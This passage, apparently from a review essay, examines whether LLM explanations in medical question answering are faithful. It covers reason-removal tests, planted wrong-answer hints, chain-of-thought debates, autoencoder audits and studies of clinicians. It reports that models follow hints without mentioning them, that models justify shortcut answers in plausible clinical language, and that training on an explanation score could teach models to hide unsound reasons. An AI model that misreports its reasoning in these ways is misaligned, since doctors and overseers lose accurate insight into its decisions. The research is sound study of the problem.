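For all three models, removing a reason harmed more answers than it improved, which is why accuracy fell. Afolabi and colleagues conclude the opposite, which would suggest that the reasons contributed little to the answers, but the two rates they compare have different bases. ChatGPT answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. Removal harmed 5% of the correct answers (about 4.6 questions) and improved 31% of the incorrect ones (about 2.5).

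Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models with 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five, and the researchers removed the mentions of one concept at a time. Their faithfulness score is the share of removals that changed the answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|\{c \in C : A(q \setminus c) \neq A(q)\}|}{|C|}$$

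Here *C* is the set of cited concepts, *A*(*q*) is the answer to the full question, and *A*(*q*∖*c*) is the answer without concept *c*. The average score was 0.233, so fewer than one in four cited concepts was necessary for the answer. Wrong answers scored higher than correct ones for every model, with overall scores of 0.398 and 0.212. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and then justify it in plausible clinical language.

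### When other evidence supports the same answer

A simpler explanation for much of this pattern is that the remaining evidence is enough to support the same decision. A doctor who diagnoses a heart attack from chest pain, an abnormal heart tracing and a raised troponin would keep the diagnosis if the troponin result went missing. This wouldn't mean that the doctor had ignored the troponin.

Suppose a model gives "heart attack" two points for each of three findings, and the next-best diagnosis has three points. If a patient has all three findings, "heart attack" scores six. Removing any one leaves four, so the answer stays the same and the faithfulness score is 0. If a patient has only two of the findings, "heart attack" scores four. Removing either one leaves two, so the answer changes and the faithfulness score is 1. The faithfulness scores differ even though the model used the findings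 in the same way for both patients.

Easy questions tend to contain several clues to the same answer, and models tend to get them right. Correct answers would therefore score lower even if the stated reasons were equally faithful. Bolla and colleagues' results fit this explanation. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 0.035 on questions that most models answered correctly and 0.382 on the hardest ones, though only 23 questions were in the hardest group. A fairer comparison would compare right and wrong answers to questions of similar difficulty.

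The removals can also be incomplete. In an example from Afolabi and colleagues, a baby has silver hair and repeated infections. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections" but left the next sentence, in which he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. Even when a question contains no second clue, a model may have several internal routes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that when researchers block one route, the model can use another.

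Chance can also raise the faithfulness score. When Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times without removing anything, OpenBioLLM-8B gave the same answer in only 73% of runs. If its answers varied as much during the removal test, about 27% would have changed anyway, which is close to its faithfulness score of 0.28. MedGemma-27B was 96% consistent and scored 0.23, so chance cannot explain most of its score. The repeated runs used a setting that adds randomness, but the paper does not report the setting used for the removal test. Random changes could also help explain why less consistent answers had higher scores, a pattern that Bolla and colleagues interpret as a warning against trusting consistency.

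They also warn against trusting agreement between models. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. However, repeated runs of a single model shared only 3–13%, so the measure probably counts the same concept in different words as different reasons.

Both papers acknowledge that redundant evidence or single removals limit their tests. If removing a reason repeatedly changes the answer, the reason was probably necessary, unless the gap left in the text caused the change. If the answer stays the same, the model may still have used the reason. The tests would be more sensitive if they recorded the change in the answer's probability, removed several findings together, or replaced a raised troponin with a normal one.

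### Planting a wrong answer

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues avoided the problem of redundant evidence by adding the cause themselves. They inserted a line into the prompt that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

| Model | Accuracy without the hint | Accuracy with the wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned using the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
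| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint. The researchers searched for set phrases such as "according to the hint", so they may have missed subtler admissions.

A claim in the prompt that an answer is correct is some evidence for that answer, so the drop in accuracy is not surprising. It is more worrying that the model's explanation doesn't acknowledge the claim's influence. If a referral letter contains "probable pulmonary embolism", a model might adopt that diagnosis and then cite only the patient's fast pulse and breathlessness. A doctor would mistake this for an independent second opinion. Race was the main influence on Ahsan and Wallace's steered models, but the models' reasoning never mentioned it either.

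A subtler cue had almost no effect. The researchers showed the models three solved examples in which the answer was always B, but the models rarely chose B when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that a similar cue had lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%. Susceptibility to one cue is therefore weak evidence of susceptibility to another, and a hospital would need to test the cues in its own notes.

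### Whether written reasoning is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is not an explanation unless researchers have checked it against the model's behaviour or internal computation. Each step should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, and the steps should include every important cause. They doubt that current models meet these conditions reliably, because a network performs many computations in parallel, while written reasoning presents one step at a time. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by combining a rough estimate with memorised patterns, but when it was asked how, its explanation was the method of carrying digits taught at school.

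Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation that leaves out a cause is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. They gave three small language models hints on general-knowledge and science questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time. Where the hint was left out, they replaced all the reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In those cases, the model had depended on reasoning that the hint test counted as unfaithful.

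Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. More samples hardly raised the chance for hints hidden in formatting or metadata. They see the increase with more samples as a sign that the model could report the hint but often left it out for brevity.

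But a doctor usually reads one explanation, not 16. If each sample has a one-in-eight chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.125)^{16} \approx 0.88$$

A model could therefore come close to Gemma's result while omitting the hint seven times out of eight.

Zaman and Srivastava's strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that bypasses it. They found that some of the effect passed through reasoning that never mentioned the hint, so such reasoning can be part of the computation, but it does not help a reader who needs to know about the hint. In the referral example, the letter might lead the model to write more about the fast pulse, and those sentences might then lead it to the diagnosis, even though they never mention the letter.

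The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both recommend causal tests. Barez and colleagues allow written reasoning to omit some internal steps, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all such reasoning is faithful. In medicine, the importance of an omission depends on whether knowing about it would change the doctor's decision.

Some researchers defend written reasoning on practical grounds. A model might copy a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and then explain it with textbook medicine, and the explanation would still help a doctor check the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues accept this but warn that such an explanation may hide systematic errors. A sound argument supported by the patient's record can justify treating that patient, however the model reached its answer, but it gives the doctor no reason to trust the model with the next patient.

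### Readable by design or audited afterwards

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly, instead of opaque models with explanations added later. Barez and colleagues consider this approach promising for language models, but note that the more readable designs so far tend to perform worse at the same size. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents the main objection, that choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk, as choosing a less accurate blood test would. It also replies that accuracy alone does not ensure better outcomes, because doctors respond differently to a computer's output than to their own judgement.

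How much accuracy a readable model loses varies, and by AUROC the loss was negligible for McInerney and colleagues' additive model on full notes. A readable model makes unsound reasons easier to find, as the HACHI team's revisions showed.

Rizzo and colleagues say that every model is explainable to some degree, and reject a strict division between interpretable and opaque models. They also distinguish explaining a model from explaining the data behind it. With an additive model, an auditor could see exactly how much a chaplain's visit adds to the predicted risk, but would still have to ask the staff when they call a chaplain.

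*Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* more modestly calls autoencoders "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools". For instance, if a model recommends an unsafe drug, its active latents might help show whether it overlooked an allergy in the record or had learned a false association. The finding would help engineers repair the model but would not show that the next recommendation was safe.

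Even an audit needs agreement on what a latent means. The article gives the example of a latent that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of a heart tracing) and "troponin". One doctor might label it "myocardial infarction" (heart attack) and another "unstable angina". The difference matters because troponin rises in a heart attack but not in unstable angina. The article recommends keeping every doctor's label and reporting how much the doctors disagree. New notes could also help settle the question. If the latent responds equally to raised and normal troponin, neither diagnosis is a good name for it.

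### Agreement with medical experts

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) measures whether an explanation gives the kinds of reasons that experts consider relevant. For each of seven tasks, specialists approved a list of criteria. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that patients over 65 are at greater risk. A language model splits each explanation into separate claims and rejects those that the patient's data do not support. It then scores each remaining claim 1, 0.5 or 0 against the criteria. The explanation's score is the average.

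Suppose an explanation for a high risk of sepsis mentions a temperature of 102°F, a fast pulse, the patient's age of 37 and visible distress. The temperature and pulse together meet a criterion, so each scores 1. The age scores 0 because it does not raise the risk, and the distress scores 0 because it is not in the record. The explanation's average score is 0.5.

| Task | Range of scores, six models and four prompts |
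|---|---|
| Sepsis risk | 0.30–0.56 |
| Risk of cardiac arrest | 0.22–0.68 |
| Safe areas to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.51–0.77 |
| Politeness of a conversation | 0.64–0.90 |
| Emotion in an online comment | 0.66–0.92 |

The medical explanations mostly scored lower than those for politeness and emotion. Asking the models to reason step by step did not consistently help, and more accurate models did not consistently give reasons closer to the experts' criteria. An AI system drafted these criteria from the medical and scientific literature, and the experts left about 90% of them unchanged, so the experts may have overlooked considerations that the draft omitted.

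T-FIX evaluates the text of an explanation, not the computation behind the prediction. If the mortality model relied on a chaplain's visit, an explanation that mentioned the visit would score lower than one that cited low blood pressure, even if blood pressure had no effect on the prediction. Training a model to raise its T-FIX score could therefore teach it to omit unsound reasons from its explanations. The score is useful evidence about medical soundness only after other tests have shown that the explanation is faithful.

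### How explanations affect doctors' decisions

Clinicians tend to like written explanations, even from a model other than the one that made the prediction. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, about a model that predicts hospital deaths from MIMIC-III admission notes. Fifteen preferred explanations written by GPT-4, and 12 preferred LIME's highlighted words. GPT-4 received the note and the predicted outcome but no information about how the model had reached it, so any match with the model's reasons would have been luck. Nobody ranked the model's attention weights first, which highlighted words such as "of" and "with".

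People can like an explanation without making better decisions with it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the other three received either a diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

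The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that received only a diagnosis. But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The group with reasoning still did better in a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, though this also removed cases in which it might have helped most.

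Spitzer and colleagues' data on GPT-4's mistakes offer little support for their suggestion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch them. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 31% with the brief standard output. With the ranked list, they repeated its first diagnosis 80% of the time. Radiologists followed the advice about as often when the explanation was wrong as when it was correct.

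Other studies also find that explanations add little protection. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with a visual explanation. Umerenkov and colleagues found that written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

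Citing real documents can help, but it can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. For each question, they then saw an AI answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether the passages supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study had no group that saw the AI answer without sources, so it does not show how much the sources contributed.

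The most revealing cases are the 48 in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Cases | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the AI's answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one supported the AI's answer | 23 | 8 (35%) |

Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive passages at random. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, so the table does not prove that the passages changed their minds. Randomly assigning physicians to see the same wrong answer with or without its sources would test whether the sources make it more convincing.
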